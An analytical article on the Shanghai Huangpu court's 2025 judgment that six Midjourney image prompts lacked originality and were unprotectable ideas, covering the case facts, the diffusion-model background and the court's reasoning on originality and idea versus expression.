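# The Shanghai ruling that AI prompts are not protected by copyright

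## The dispute and the law it was decided under

A prompt is the text that a user types into a generative AI system to describe the output they want. On 6 November 2025 the Huangpu District People's Court, a trial court in central Shanghai, decided whether copyright covered six sets of prompts that a company had written for Midjourney, an AI image generator. The company claimed each set as a literary work, the category in Chinese copyright law for works expressed in words, and accused others of copying the prompts and using the resulting images. The court dismissed the whole claim because it found that the prompts lacked originality and were closer to ideas, which copyright does not cover, than to expression.

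The judges accepted that a prompt may count as a protected work if its language goes beyond bare instructions and shows literary originality, according to translated extracts published by Barry Sookman, a Canadian copyright lawyer. Some coverage left this out. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported a ruling that AI prompts do not qualify as copyrightable works, which goes further than the judges did. Anyone asking whether a different prompt is protected has to apply the reasoning again to that prompt.

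### What happened

In August 2022, a cultural communication company entered the prompts and generated its images, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*. The prompts were in English and described Art Nouveau-style illustrations of jellyfish, butterflies and other natural subjects in the manner of the painter Alphonse Mucha. The Midjourney account used was named "BYShanC", according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court*, a post by the American attorney Aaron Wininger.

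The company put its pictures online and soon noticed an account on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, with pictures that looked nearly identical. Some of these also appeared in an illustrated art book credited to two people surnamed Zhu and Sheng, according to Hu Guyue, a judge of the Huangpu court quoted by 环球网 (Huanqiu, a Chinese news site).

Midjourney showed users' prompts to the public alongside the images, so the company could search for the source. It found a second account, "UNI2T", which had entered prompts identical to the company's six sets and had generated similar images. The parties also disputed whether the defendants controlled that account.

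The company sued, asking that the defendants stop and pay it 9,000 yuan (about US$1,300). The defendants argued that a prompt is not a work, that writing one is not an act of creation, and that the company had not proved it owned the prompts.

The case number is (2025) Hu 0101 Min Chu 14775. "Hu" is the usual abbreviation for Shanghai, "0101" is the code of the Huangpu court, and "Min Chu" marks a civil case at first instance. "2025" is the year the case was filed, which was more than two years after the company typed the prompts.

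TechNode ran a few lines in English the day after the judgment, and MLex's *Chinese court rejects copyright claims over AI prompts in landmark case* (2025) followed on 17 November. Most English-speaking readers learned of the case in March 2026, when the National Law Review carried Wininger's post, *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026), on the 9th and Sookman's law firm, McCarthy Tétrault, reposted his analysis as *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026) on the 27th. Those readers could easily mistake it for a ruling from that spring.

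MLex correctly called the judgment Shanghai's first on copyright in prompts, but another Chinese court had already considered the question. China Law Insight reports that on 19 March 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, in *Feng v. Dongshan Company*, refused protection to a plaintiff's AI-generated pictures and held that the prompts were not copyrightable either. The pictures seem to have been the main subject of that case, whereas the plaintiff in Huangpu relied entirely on the prompts.

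### Who sued whom

The published accounts disagree about the parties. Sookman calls the case *Chengdu Cultural Communication Co., Ltd v Information Technology (Shanghai) Co., Ltd.*, and notes that he worked from an unofficial and unverified Google translation. City News Service and 环球网 describe a company suing two individuals, Zhu and Sheng. TechNode also reports two defendants.

It is safer to treat the two individual users as the defendants, since 环球网 bases its account on an interview with a judge of the court that heard the case. But the Shanghai technology company may not be just a translation error. Xiaohongshu's operator is called Xingyin Information Technology (Shanghai) Co., Ltd., and Chinese courts commonly blank out the distinctive part of a company's name when they publish a judgment. Without that part, the name matches the defendant in Sookman's caption. The plaintiff may have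 sued the platform along with the two users, but this is a guess, and neither Chinese outlet mentions a third defendant.

The sources disagree less about the plaintiff. City News Service calls it a cultural communication company, TechNode a visual art company, and DDG's *Prompts, AI and Copyright* (2026), a note from a French law firm, a visual creation company. These could all describe the same business. Only its city is in doubt. 环球网 puts it in Shanghai, and Sookman's caption puts it in Chengdu. Chengdu may well be correct, because translation software seldom invents a city, and a journalist could easily have assumed that a company suing in Shanghai came from there. The court's reasoning does not depend on the city. A formal citation should use the case number and take the names from the Chinese judgment, which the legal publisher Zhichanku has posted and China IP Law Update links to.

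The Huangpu court's judgment most likely stands unchanged, as there is no sign of an appeal. 环球网 calls the decision a first-instance judgment and doesn't mention an appeal, although the same report states that neither side appealed in another AI case, from Hangzhou. Parties in an ordinary Chinese civil case have 15 days from service of the judgment to appeal, so the time probably ran out before the end of 2025. A year after the judgment, a Korean lawyer's column, 정 (2026), *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가*, still gave the dismissal as the outcome. The Shanghai High People's Court has also since published the dispute as a typical case, which would be odd if an appeal were still pending.

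### From prompt to picture

Much of the argument depends on what a prompt does inside the model. The judges divided a Midjourney prompt into three parts. An image prompt is an existing picture that the user supplies as a visual reference. A text prompt is the description in words. Suffix parameters are short settings at the end of the prompt, such as the picture's proportions or how far the results may vary. Users can enter text alone, text with suffix parameters, or all three parts together.

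The text usually has the most influence on the result. It can be a single word, a phrase or a sentence, and when it is short or vague, Midjourney fills in the detail with its default style. The judges then added that, because of the nature of this model, its prompts consist only of words or phrases. This is hard to reconcile with their statement just before that the text can be a sentence, and it matters because they went on to count the lack of grammatical structure against the plaintiff.

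Sookman reproduces the six sets as text prompts only, each a line of English phrases separated by commas. If his versions are complete, the company supplied no reference picture and left every setting at its default.

Midjourney's makers have not published its full design. The court described Midjourney as a tool that uses deep learning methods, such as diffusion models, and is trained on many pictures paired with text.

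Training begins with a picture and its caption. A program adds random noise to the picture, a little at first and then more, until only static is left. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the amount of noise, and predicts the noise. When the prediction is bad, the training program adjusts the network. After enough pictures, the network can estimate what to subtract from a noisy image to bring it closer to one that fits the caption.

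Generation runs the other way. The system splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that the network can use. (The plaintiff described this step to the court, to explain why good prompts tend to be strings of phrases.) The system then fills a blank image with static and removes the noise in stages. Many systems make two estimates at each stage, one that ignores the prompt, *e*₀, and one that takes it into account, *e*₁. They combine the two:

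*e* = *e*₀ + *w*(*e*₁ − *e*₀)

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes, and *w* sets how strongly that difference affects the result. After a few dozen stages, the noise has become a picture.

The prompt therefore guides a process that starts from random static. A number called the seed determines the static, and Midjourney picks a new seed for each run unless the user fixes one. Two people who enter the same line about a turquoise butterfly should both get a turquoise butterfly in the same style and on the same kind of paper, but the veins in the wings and the ornament in the margins will differ. The pictures would differ more if the model version changed between the two runs.

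In the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), a dispute over a portrait made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, the judges had the system run in court. Changing individual prompt words or parameters produced a different picture, according to the court's summary in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), its collection of typical AI cases.

The pictures in the Shanghai case were nearly identical to the company's, as one would expect if someone had run the same prompts again. Reposted copies of the company's files would have matched exactly. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a stranger who chose the same subject, painter and paper could get a similar picture with different words. The matching text on Midjourney was much stronger evidence.

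### What counts as a work

Copyright in China protects only works. Article 3 of the Copyright Law defines a work as an original intellectual achievement in literature, art or science that can be expressed in some form. That wording took effect in June 2021, so it already applied when the company wrote its prompts. The article then lists types of work, starting with written works and ending with a catch-all for other intellectual achievements that have the characteristics of a work. The law therefore does not exclude a text just because it is of an unusual kind.

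In *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing judges applied the definition one part at a time and found that the portrait met every part. It plainly belonged to the field of art and had a form. It was an intellectual achievement because the user had put thought into it, from the first conception to the choice of the final picture. It was original because the user had made it independently and it reflected that user's own choices and taste. A prompt usually meets the first parts of the definition without much trouble, since it is already a piece of text and somebody had to think of it, but a claim is more likely to fail on originality.

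Originality in this sense has two requirements. The author must have created the work rather than copied it, and the work must show the author's own creative choices. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a person can compose a line without any help and still produce something that anyone in the trade would have written. The work does not have to be novel in the patent sense, and effort alone does not make it original. The Huangpu judges wrote that human input must be "creative, not merely laborious."

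Copyright law also distinguishes ideas from expression. It protects the particular way someone expresses an idea but leaves the idea free for others to use. *著作权侵权面面观* (雷, 2023), a Sichuan University lecture, illustrates the rule with the Tang dynasty poets Li Bai and Du Fu, who both wrote about missing home on a moonlit night. Li Bai looks up at the moon, then lowers his head and thinks of home. Du Fu writes that the dew turns white from tonight and that the moon is brightest over his home village. If both poets were alive today, neither could stop the other from writing about homesickness and moonlight, but each could object to the copying of his lines.

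The rule is easy to apply to two finished poems. It is harder to apply when the disputed text is itself a plan for something else, such as an outline, a set of game rules or a description of a painting that does not yet exist. 朱 (2025), in *电子游戏著作权保护中思想与表达的界分方法*, a law journal article on separating idea from expression in video games, concedes that the line is very uncertain in individual cases. The article argues that no single standard will do, because both terms are vague and "idea" has several meanings. Some critics regard the distinction as mere rhetoric that courts use to justify a result. 朱 replies that judges have to draw the line anyway and need a better method for doing it. A prompt is especially hard to classify because it is a fixed string of words, as expression is, but its purpose is to tell a machine what kind of picture somebody wants, which looks like an idea.

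### The rights the company claimed

Article 10 of the Copyright Law gives the author of a work several separate rights, and the company said that the defendants had infringed four of them. Reproduction is the right to make copies, including digital ones. Distribution is the right to supply the public with the original or copies by sale or gift. Dissemination over information networks is the right to put a work online so that people can reach it at a time and place of their choosing. These three are economic rights, while attribution is the author's personal right to claim authorship and have a name on the work.

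The reproduction claim fits the facts reasonably well, because anyone who enters another person's prompt into Midjourney copies the text. The other claims fit less well. The company claimed the prompts as its work, but according to published accounts, the defendants put pictures on Xiaohongshu and in the art book. To win on the book, the company needed the court to accept that publishing an image amounts to distributing the prompt behind it. To win on attribution, it needed the court to treat Zhu and Sheng's credit for the pictures as a failure to credit the writer of the prompts.

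The company compared its prompts with film scripts and stage designs, perhaps to close this gap, but the comparison does so only partly. Chinese law has separate rights for filming a script and for adapting a work into a new one, and neither is among the four rights that China IP Law Update lists. The gap did not affect the outcome, because the court found no work in the first place, but a claimant whose prompts did qualify as works would have to address it.

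### The order of the questions

For a judge with a disputed prompt, the law comes down to four questions:

1. Is the wording original, in that it comes from the claimant and shows the claimant's own creative choices?
2. Is the prompt expression, or only an idea for an output?
3. Can the claimant prove authorship of the prompt, and prove that the defendant copied it?
4. Does the defendant have a defence? Zhu and Sheng offered two: that Midjourney's terms of service leave prompts open for others to reuse, and that any use was fair because it was for personal study.

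A claimant has to succeed on all four. In Huangpu, the plaintiff lost on two of them, originality and the distinction between idea and expression. The judges added that it would also have failed on copying, because it had not linked the second Midjourney account to the defendants.

The order of the first two questions is debatable. 朱 points out that the originality requirement applies to expression, not ideas, which suggests that a court should set the ideas aside before asking whether what remains is original. The Huangpu judges began with originality. The order does not affect the result when both answers are no, but it could matter for a prompt that expresses a striking idea in ordinary words. A judge who starts with originality may credit the claimant with the idea before noticing that copyright does not protect it.

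## First question: is the wording of the prompt original?

The company claimed its prompts as written works, so the judges had to look at the words themselves. There were not many of them. In the versions that Barry Sookman reproduces, the shortest of the six prompts runs to 25 words and the longest to 38. The judges sorted the phrases into five parts: artistic style, main subject, material and detail, scientific context, and composition. Sorted that way, the six look like this:

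| Prompt | Artistic style | Main subject | Material and detail | Scientific context | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Art Nouveau, Mucha | aquamarine jellyfish (*Stygiomedusa gigantea*) | "Ancient hand-painted manuscripts", papyrus, delicate texture, gold-inlaid wooden frame | none | mirror symmetry |
| 2 | Art Nouveau, Mucha | turquoise butterfly | hand-drawn manuscript, papyrus, delicate texture | "Biological notes" | central, mirror symmetry |
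| 3 | Art Nouveau, Mucha | lapis lazuli butterfly | hand-drawn manuscript, papyrus, delicate texture | "Biological notes" | mirror symmetry |
| 4 | Art Nouveau, Mucha | amethyst gem tree | hand-drawn manuscript, papyrus | "Notes for organisms", encyclopedia of plants, "interpretative statement" | central, mirror symmetry |
| 5 | Art Nouveau, Mucha | emerald ganoderma (a bracket fungus) | hand-drawn manuscript, papyrus, "Intricate, elaborate", rich texture | "biolysical analysis", explanation of plants, encyclopedia of plants | central |
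| 6 | Art Nouveau, Mucha | brocade carp in black opal | hand-drawn manuscript, papyrus, fine koi texture | biological analysis, "biological signs", encyclopedia of marine life | central |

("Biolysical" is the spelling in Sookman's copy of the fifth prompt. The court's list has "biophysical", and the company may have meant "biological".)

Art Nouveau, Mucha, papyrus, a gemstone and some kind of manuscript appear in all six prompts. Mirror symmetry appears in four, and so does a centred subject, though not in the same four. The two butterfly prompts have 23 words in common and differ only in the gemstone and in the phrase "Central composition", which the company left out of the lapis lazuli prompt.

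The company appears to have written one prompt and changed the subject each time, without always checking that the rest still fit. It requested an encyclopedia of plants for Ganoderma, which is a fungus, and an encyclopedia of marine life for the carp, which is a freshwater fish. Reusing wording does not rule out originality, since a poet can also keep to a fixed form. But these six prompts give a judge less evidence of the author's own choices than six separately written texts would.

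### The company's choices and the court's answers

The company argued that its experience, taste and knowledge showed in how it had selected, combined and arranged phrases that anyone may use. It did not claim the word "papyrus" or the name Mucha. The defendants replied that the phrases were trade terms and proper nouns and that their order had no particular meaning. They said that choosing the phrases took "appreciation, not creative ability", and compared it to typing keywords into the search engine Baidu.

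The Baidu comparison is weak because a searcher wants pages that already exist. The wider point about appreciation would also exclude anthologies, which Chinese law protects. The judges did not adopt that point. They wrote that an author's "choices, arrangements, and design" can make a text original if they reflect individuality.

The defendants also argued more broadly that writing a prompt is never a creative act. They said that AI splits creation into two stages, and that the prompt belongs to the process, not the result. They also said that people create to communicate with other people, whereas a prompt only instructs a machine, and that uncreative activity can't produce something original, however much of it there is. But a diary that nobody else will ever read can be a work, and other people did read the prompts on Midjourney. The judges implicitly rejected this argument too when they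 accepted that some prompts could qualify.

They found no arrangement in these six. The elements were "simply listed", they wrote, with no grammatical or logical connection, structural progression or narrative sequence. They gave the example of the jellyfish prompt, where "Ancient hand-painted manuscripts" and "Complex and delicate jellyfish texture" each mean something but are not connected to each other.

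The court overstated the point a little when it called the keywords disordered, which is hard to reconcile with its own finding that the prompts share a basic five-part structure. Every prompt opens with the style and the subject and closes with the composition. Still, the order is like that of a form someone fills in, and rearranging the middle phrases would lose nothing.

The company explained the missing grammar by saying that a model works from tokens, so short phrases suit it best. That is doubtful, since Midjourney also accepts full sentences. If it is true, it helps the defendants, because if the model requires a form, that form is not the company's own choice, and the originality has to come from somewhere else. In *Copyrightability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts*, a conference paper from a Shanghai law school, Wu argues for protecting some prompts but concedes that copyright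 does not cover what a prompt does as a tool, and that a prompt can qualify only through original expression in its text.

The remaining issue was whether the content of the phrases was original. The company first argued that it had applied Mucha's style to animals and plants, while Mucha mostly drew people, especially beautiful young women, and designed advertisements. The judges answered that painters often apply a familiar style to a new subject. Art history supports their view, since Art Nouveau designers often used flowers and insects, and Mucha's 1902 pattern book, *Documents décoratifs*, contains many drawings of plants.

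The company also relied on its naming scheme, which pairs a gemstone with a living thing in each subject. The judges considered this another common technique, since artists link stones with animals and plants through colour, form or symbolism. René Lalique, a French jeweller of Mucha's time, made dragonflies out of gold, enamel and gems. Three of the six gemstone names (aquamarine, turquoise and emerald) are also everyday words for colours, so "Turquoise Butterfly" may mean only a blue-green butterfly.

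The company had a stronger argument about the scheme as a whole. It said that it had combined Mucha's line, papyrus and a naturalist's notes into a fictional, ancient-looking record of plants that was both fantastical and realistic. The judges did not fully answer this. They considered the combinations in pairs, Mucha with animals and gemstones with animals, and found each pair familiar, but two familiar pairs can form an unfamiliar whole. They said only that phrases such as "Hand drawn manuscript" and "Biological notes" inform the AI of a style and a scene without giving either any special meaning. However, somebody else could carry out the same scheme in entirely different words, so whatever is original in it seems to lie in the concept, which is a poor basis for a claim to the wording.

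Finally, the company argued that length does not matter, because even a very short text can be rich. The judges agreed that the law sets no minimum number of words, but they required "completeness of expression" and some depth. To show that the prompts lacked both, they quoted phrases of two or three words. Almost any text looks incomplete in pieces that small, and the company had claimed whole prompts. Even so, a reader learns hardly more from the whole turquoise prompt than from its separate phrases.

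### Creative, not merely laborious

The court's general test matters more than these answers for anyone with a different prompt. The judges looked for "substantial intellectual creativity" in how a user designs and adjusts a prompt, and for personal expression in the result. A prompt will usually fail this test if the user only reshuffles generic terms or stacks up common style words, even over days of revision. It may pass if the user works out a concept and chooses words for their meaning, and the result has an aesthetic direction of its own.

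The judges wrote that a more specific and detailed prompt is more likely to qualify, and also that originality does not depend on length or complexity. These remarks can both be true because each added detail gives the writer another chance to choose something personal, but the writer may use a stock term every time. A hundred-word prompt made up entirely of terms like "masterpiece", "highly detailed" and "cinematic lighting" would still be generic.

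A rare combination does not make a prompt original either. Suppose that each of the court's five parts has 20 stock options. A user who takes one from each can produce any of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different prompts, most of which nobody will have typed before. A program that picked options at random could produce them too. If a defendant's prompt exactly matches the first user's, that is good evidence of copying, but it does not show that the first user made a creative choice.

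Wu would give more weight to the work behind a prompt. Results vary between runs, so the designer has to test and refine the prompt, and in a field such as medicine also has to know the subject. Wu concludes that this work goes beyond "sweat of the brow", the legal term for mere effort, and may deserve protection. The Huangpu judges would probably reply that a user learns from testing which wording works on a given model. That knowledge can be valuable and take skill to acquire without leaving anything personal in the text.

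*论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (万 and 李, 2026), an article on the purpose of copyright in the age of AI, also argues that elaborate instructions do not necessarily establish originality. The article is about content that AI generates from instructions, whereas a user writes a prompt directly, so its argument applies only partly to prompts. It supports the court on the narrower point that complexity is not the same as originality.

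It is less clear how much originality the judges required. They wrote of a "unique aesthetic orientation", in Sookman's translation, and repeatedly asked what artists commonly do. This comes close to requiring novelty, which copyright does not do. It makes more sense to treat common practice as evidence, because a choice that many people in the field would have made reveals little about the person who made it.

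环球网 put the positive side of the test more mildly. A prompt may be a work, in its summary, when it reflects personal choice and design and forms a complete and coherent expression. 정 reads the judgment as leaving open narrative structure, distinctive wording or grammar, and a high degree of creative editing, any of which might do. On that reading an unusual arrangement of words could be enough, whereas 环球网 adds coherence as a condition. A claimant would be wise to plan for the stricter version. Most company prompts would fail both, because, as 정 points out, they are lists of keywords and conditions. (The same choices may still help someone who claims the picture: Zhu Ge, the judge in *Li v. Liu*, said that differences in prompt design can reflect original human input, according to Huanqiu.)

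### Does a written work need grammar?

The judgment is weakest where it adds to the definition of a written work. The 2013 version of the Implementing Regulations of the Copyright Law lists novels, poems, essays and papers as written works and does not mention grammar, inner structure or narrative. The definition of a work in Article 3 of the Law itself, in the wording adopted by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2020), does not mention them either.

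The judges also found that the prompts lacked the necessary "artistic beauty". The Regulations require aesthetic significance of fine art, but not of writing. A chemistry paper, for example, would probably not meet such a standard.

A well-known Chinese poem is a counterexample to the grammar point. "Autumn Thoughts", a short poem usually credited to the Yuan dynasty writer Ma Zhiyuan, opens with nine images and no verb joining them: withered vines, old trees, crows at dusk, a small bridge, a stream, houses, an old road, the west wind, a thin horse. A court that insisted on grammar would have to call those lines a list.

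The best reply on the judges' behalf is that the order of the images matters in the same poem. The reader goes from a bleak landscape to a house and back out to the road, then to a sunset and a heartbroken traveller at the edge of the world. Putting the horse first would spoil the poem, whereas moving "Papyrus" to the front of the butterfly prompt would make no difference to a reader.

On this view, the judges had to find the author's individuality either in the phrases or in the connections between them. The phrases were trade vocabulary, and nothing connected them. So the judges were not ruling that every written work needs grammar. Grammar and narrative are two common ways to connect phrases, and another way might have been enough.

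This reading is generous, because the judges treated the prompts' loose form as a failing in itself, but it fits how the case has since been reported. When the Shanghai High People's Court published the dispute as a typical case, City News Service mentioned a simplistic form and conventional descriptions but not grammar or narrative. Later courts would do well to rely on the conventional terms too, since that finding needs no new definition of a written work.

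Sookman raises a different objection. He doubts that the judges appreciated how much each phrase conveys to Midjourney about style, tone, texture and layout, and he suggests that the full instructions might amount to the kind of sequence they wanted. But when he used ChatGPT to spell out what each prompt meant, its explanation of the carp prompt included iridescent highlights and a fish curved in Mucha's "signature pose", neither of which is in the prompt. ChatGPT presumably added them from what it had learned about Mucha and opals, and the company cannot claim as its own expression what a reader or a machine adds.

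### A claim to the selection

The company might have done better to claim copyright in a compilation. Article 15 of the Copyright Law gives copyright to a person who gathers works, parts of works, or data and other material that are not works, if the selection or arrangement is original. A compilation does not need sentences that lead into one another. Sookman notes that the judges acknowledged original compilations but never considered whether the court's requirements about linguistic structure apply to them. The judges also did not consider whether the six sets together might be a compilation.

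王 (2026), in *经过大量AI干预完成的短片是否属于作品*, a legal advice column, gives an example of such a claim. The makers of a short film called *Paper Kite* wrote a script, generated clips of up to about 15 seconds, and produced more than ten times the footage they needed. 王, a law professor, considers the finished film a compilation, because the makers' selection and ordering of the clips were original even though no single clip was. The protection is therefore narrow. Posting the whole film infringes, but copying a second or two of it does not.

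The compilation argument is not promising for a single prompt. The turquoise prompt contains eight stock phrases, and the company would have to show that choosing those eight was original. It already argued more or less this when it claimed the prompt was a written work, and the judges found the choices conventional. Calling the prompt a compilation would avoid the objection about grammar but not that finding.

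The set of six prompts is a better candidate for protection. Matching six stones to six subjects leaves more room for choice than writing one prompt. Whoever ran the second Midjourney account had also taken the whole set, as a compilation claim requires.

But nothing in the published accounts suggests that the company had put these six prompts together as a series before it sued. There may be six only because someone copied those six, in which case the copier made the selection. The repetition also weakens the case, because once the company had its template, it chose little more than a stone, a subject and a few details each time. Even if the company won, a rival could still copy one prompt, or use the template for a new subject, such as a topaz beetle.

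In the judges' defence, the company had claimed each set as a written work, and the judges had no duty to build a better case for it. They also had a policy reason for caution, writing that if copyright covered short strings of keywords, others who used the same or similar words to guide an AI might face infringement claims, and ordinary language would become private property. The danger is smaller than they suggest, because a coincidental match does not infringe copyright. It is still real on a platform such as Midjourney, where prompts were on public display and a user could struggle to prove that a match was accidental.

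### The butterfly prompt rewritten

Rewriting the turquoise prompt helps to separate the court's objections. The first version adds nothing except grammar:

> Draw a turquoise butterfly in the Art Nouveau style of Alphonse Mucha, as a hand-drawn manuscript on papyrus. Give the butterfly a complex and delicate texture, place it in the centre with mirror symmetry, and add biological notes.

Rewriting the eight phrases as full sentences would probably not make the prompt original. The judges could no longer object to the missing grammar, but nearly all their other reasons would still apply. The terms would be just as conventional, no sentence would build on the one before it, and most people who did the same rewrite would produce something very similar.

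Suppose the user had written this instead:

> The naturalist painted the butterfly quickly, before its turquoise faded. Fine brown cracks run through both wings, like the glaze on an old bowl. The left wing tore when he caught it, so he copied the right one in its place, and the two halves match too well. Mucha's long stems climb the edges of the papyrus and close over the insect's head. The naturalist's notes fill the gaps, neat at the top and hurried at the bottom, where he was losing the light.

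The paragraph keeps the subject, painter, papyrus, notes and symmetry, but it is no longer a bare list. The objection about narrative no longer applies either, because one event leads to another and the paragraph makes sense without a picture. The judges had also complained that the company's phrases gave the style and the scene no special meaning. Here the mirror symmetry has one, since it comes from a small deception by the naturalist. If ten writers were given the same eight keywords, it is very unlikely that two of them would write this paragraph.

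The objection that the elements are conventional still applies in part. Mucha, papyrus and a gem-coloured insect are as familiar in a paragraph as in a list, and the user could not stop others from combining them. A judge would have to find originality in the remaining details: the cracked glaze, the copied wing and the handwriting that gets worse. If the paragraph qualified for copyright, protection would cover only its particular expression. A rival could reduce it to the original eight keywords without taking anything that belonged to the user, and perhaps get a fairly similar picture.

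No image generator can show that the left wing was once torn, because the naturalist has painted over the damage. The detail that contributes most to the text's originality therefore has almost no effect on the image, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that copyright will protect a prompt's commercial value. The company, by contrast, chose its phrases entirely for their effect on the image.

Who wrote the paragraph also matters. Many users ask a chatbot to expand a few keywords into a full prompt. In a commentary of September 2026, officials of the Supreme People's Court listed human creation among the elements of a work, according to 安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. A user who typed eight keywords and let a chatbot add the torn wing would have trouble showing human creation. Without the chatbot's additions, the user would be left with the kind of list that the Huangpu judges rejected.

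## Second question: is the prompt an idea or an expression?

The judges had already found the six prompts unoriginal, which was enough to dismiss the claim, but they gave a separate reason for dismissing it, that the prompts were ideas. They wrote that ideas are abstract and include thoughts, concepts, theories and designs, whereas expression is concrete. The prompts listed visual elements, a style and a form of presentation. The judges said these amounted to "what kind of painting I want the AI to generate" (in Sookman's translation), which they classed as an idea.

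The judges also said that only the specific lines and colours that show the turquoise butterfly's form, details and style, or the painting's emotional atmosphere, could count as expression. A text prompt has no lines or colours, so no text prompt for a picture could pass this test. Yet the same judges gave an example of a prompt that might count as expression.

### Snow and pear blossom

The judges gave "write an article about snow" and "create a painting of snow" as examples of ordinary prompts. Each names a subject and a medium and leaves everything else to the machine. They contrasted these with a user who types "Suddenly, like a spring breeze overnight, thousands of pear trees blossomed" as a starting point for the AI's work. They wrote that this text goes beyond a functional instruction and reflects distinctive choices of language, so copyright may cover it.

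The words are a couplet from "Song of White Snow", a farewell poem by the eighth-century Tang poet Cen Shen, who served on the empire's north-western frontier. Snow has come early, in the eighth lunar month, and Cen Shen compares the white branches to pear trees that have flowered overnight. The couplet does not contain the word "snow", which appears in the line before it.

A user could type either the couplet or "create a painting of snow" for the same purpose, so the difference between them must lie in the wording. A text therefore does not lose protection just because someone gives it to a machine. A protected text can also be short, since the couplet has only fourteen characters. This passage is hard to reconcile with DDG's conclusion from the judgment that prompts remain tools "however sophisticated they may be".

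The example is less useful for deciding where an idea becomes an expression, because nearly every prompt that anyone might sue over lies between "a painting of snow" and one of the most famous couplets in Chinese. Cen Shen, who wrote the couplet, died more than 1,200 years ago, and a user who typed it would own no copyright in it, so the judges must have meant a new line of similar originality.

The couplet is also a poor instruction, because an image generator given only the couplet would quite likely produce an orchard in spring. Perhaps the judges thought of it as material for the AI to work on, since their imaginary user writes the couplet and then asks for something based on it. On that reading, copyright would cover the couplet as verse that happens to be in a prompt, and the request around it would still be an idea.

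### Words or pictures

The company claimed a literary work, whose expression is made of words. The test of lines and colours is for fine art, and a novel would fail it. 北京互联网法院 (the Beijing Internet Court) used nearly the same terms in *Li v. Liu*, when it classed the portrait as a flat artwork of lines and colours with aesthetic significance. Those terms suited that case because the plaintiff was claiming a picture.

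An earlier Beijing case is a better guide. The writer Chiung Yao sued over a television script that followed the plot of her own script, *Meihualao*. According to a case summary by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the Beijing High People's Court held that expression includes a work's final text and can also include its story, if the plot is specific enough to reflect the author's own choices. Theme and subject matter remain free for anyone to use. Of the 21 plot points Chiung Yao claimed, the court accepted nine as protected expression.

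Under the distinction between idea and expression, anyone may use the idea of a turquoise butterfly in the manner of Mucha, while the sentence describing it may or may not be original. Someone who paints a butterfly after reading the prompt has taken the idea, while someone who copies the sentence has taken whatever expression it contains. The Huangpu judges' reasoning would be right if the company had claimed copyright in the picture, but it claimed copyright in the text.

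The company was partly responsible for the confusion, because its real aim was to stop the use of the pictures. A court that saw the prompts as a way to control pictures had good reason to point out that the drawing came from something other than the prompts.

朱 suggests a method that would have kept the two apart. A judge would start with the expression that copyright could protect, then exclude ideas step by step, using a different test for each kind. For the turquoise prompt, the judge would start with the eight phrases and remove the subject, the painter's style and the standard terms for materials and layout, leaving little more than "complex and delicate". The company would still have lost, but a prompt with more expression could be protected under this method.

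The choice of test would matter for a long prompt in plain prose. Suppose a user spends two pages describing a kitchen at dusk: what is on the table, who has just left, how the light reaches the sink. Under the test of lines and colours, the prompt still only describes the kind of painting the user wants. Under the ordinary test for writing, it could be a protected description, as a novelist's account of an imaginary painting could be.

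The pear-blossom passage supports the ordinary test, although the judges' demand for "artistic expression" leaves some doubt about whether prose that is precise but not artistic would qualify. If copyright would protect such a prompt printed in a magazine, it should also protect it when someone types it into Midjourney.

### Searching, instructing and coding

The defendants also used their comparison with a Baidu search, discussed under originality, to argue that entering a prompt is not an act of publication. This does not help them much, because Chinese copyright does not depend on publication. The company replied that its prompts were creative rather than search-based, since they were meant to generate original content.

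This is a fair description of what Midjourney does, but it doesn't identify a difference in the text users type. A user can type "turquoise butterfly Mucha papyrus" into either service, and it would be strange if the same four words were a literary work in one and not in the other. The comparison works better as a remark about these particular prompts, which read much like search queries.

The defendants also argued that a prompt only instructs a machine. But a computer program also instructs a machine, and Chinese law lists software as a protected kind of work. Copyright covers the code as written, and other programmers may write different code that achieves the same result.

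The company insisted that its prompts were not code because it wanted to show that it had written in natural language, free from the limits of a programming language. In doing so, it gave up a useful comparison. Wu argues for protecting prompts on the grounds that they, like code, are texts that somebody arranges to perform a function, and a US appeals court accepted in 1983 that code could be a literary work. The comparison would not have won protection for these six prompts, though, because a single short command may involve none of the many choices about how to write it that go into a substantial program.

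The defendants cited the U.S. Copyright Office for the view that prompts merely convey ideas. The passage they seem to have had in mind, which the law firm Finnegan quotes, describes prompts as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas. But the Office was explaining why a user who supplies only prompts is not the author of the resulting picture, and that user can still be the author of the prompt. The Office's announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), describes the report's subject as the copyrightability of outputs.

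The defendants had better support for their argument that prompts are methods, which foreign copyright laws commonly exclude as well. Mondaq's *China's Courts Reject Copyright for Game Rules* describes two Chinese appeals over the strategy games *Infinite Borders: Three Kingdoms* and *Rise of Kingdoms*. Both courts held that game rules are ideas or methods, however complex or creative they are. (朱 would go further than these courts and treat a sufficiently specific game structure as expression.)

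The game cases are a reason for some caution about the Huangpu judges' remark that a detailed prompt is more likely to qualify. A user who adds forty requirements describes a narrower range of pictures, but the prompt may still be a specification, because the detail counts only if it shows in the writing.

### A recipe, a commission and a screenplay

A recipe, like a prompt, describes how to make something. Any cook is generally free to use its ingredients and steps, but the food writer may have copyright in the wording. *Chinese High People's Court ruling sheds light on the protection of non-conventional works* (Quan and Zhang, 2022) discusses a 2021 case in which the Shaanxi High People's Court protected the presentation of a dish called Feizixiao, although the presentation did not qualify as fine art. The ruling concerned the look of the food and doesn't settle whether the words of a recipe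 are a work.

The company's prompts resemble the list of ingredients more than the food writer's prose. Prompts also differ from recipes in a way that supports the court's caution, because a Midjourney user has to enter the prompt to run it, while a cook can follow a recipe without copying a word. Copyright in a recipe's text mainly restricts people who republish it, but copyright in a prompt would also restrict people who only want to use it, unless they reworded it and accepted a somewhat different picture.

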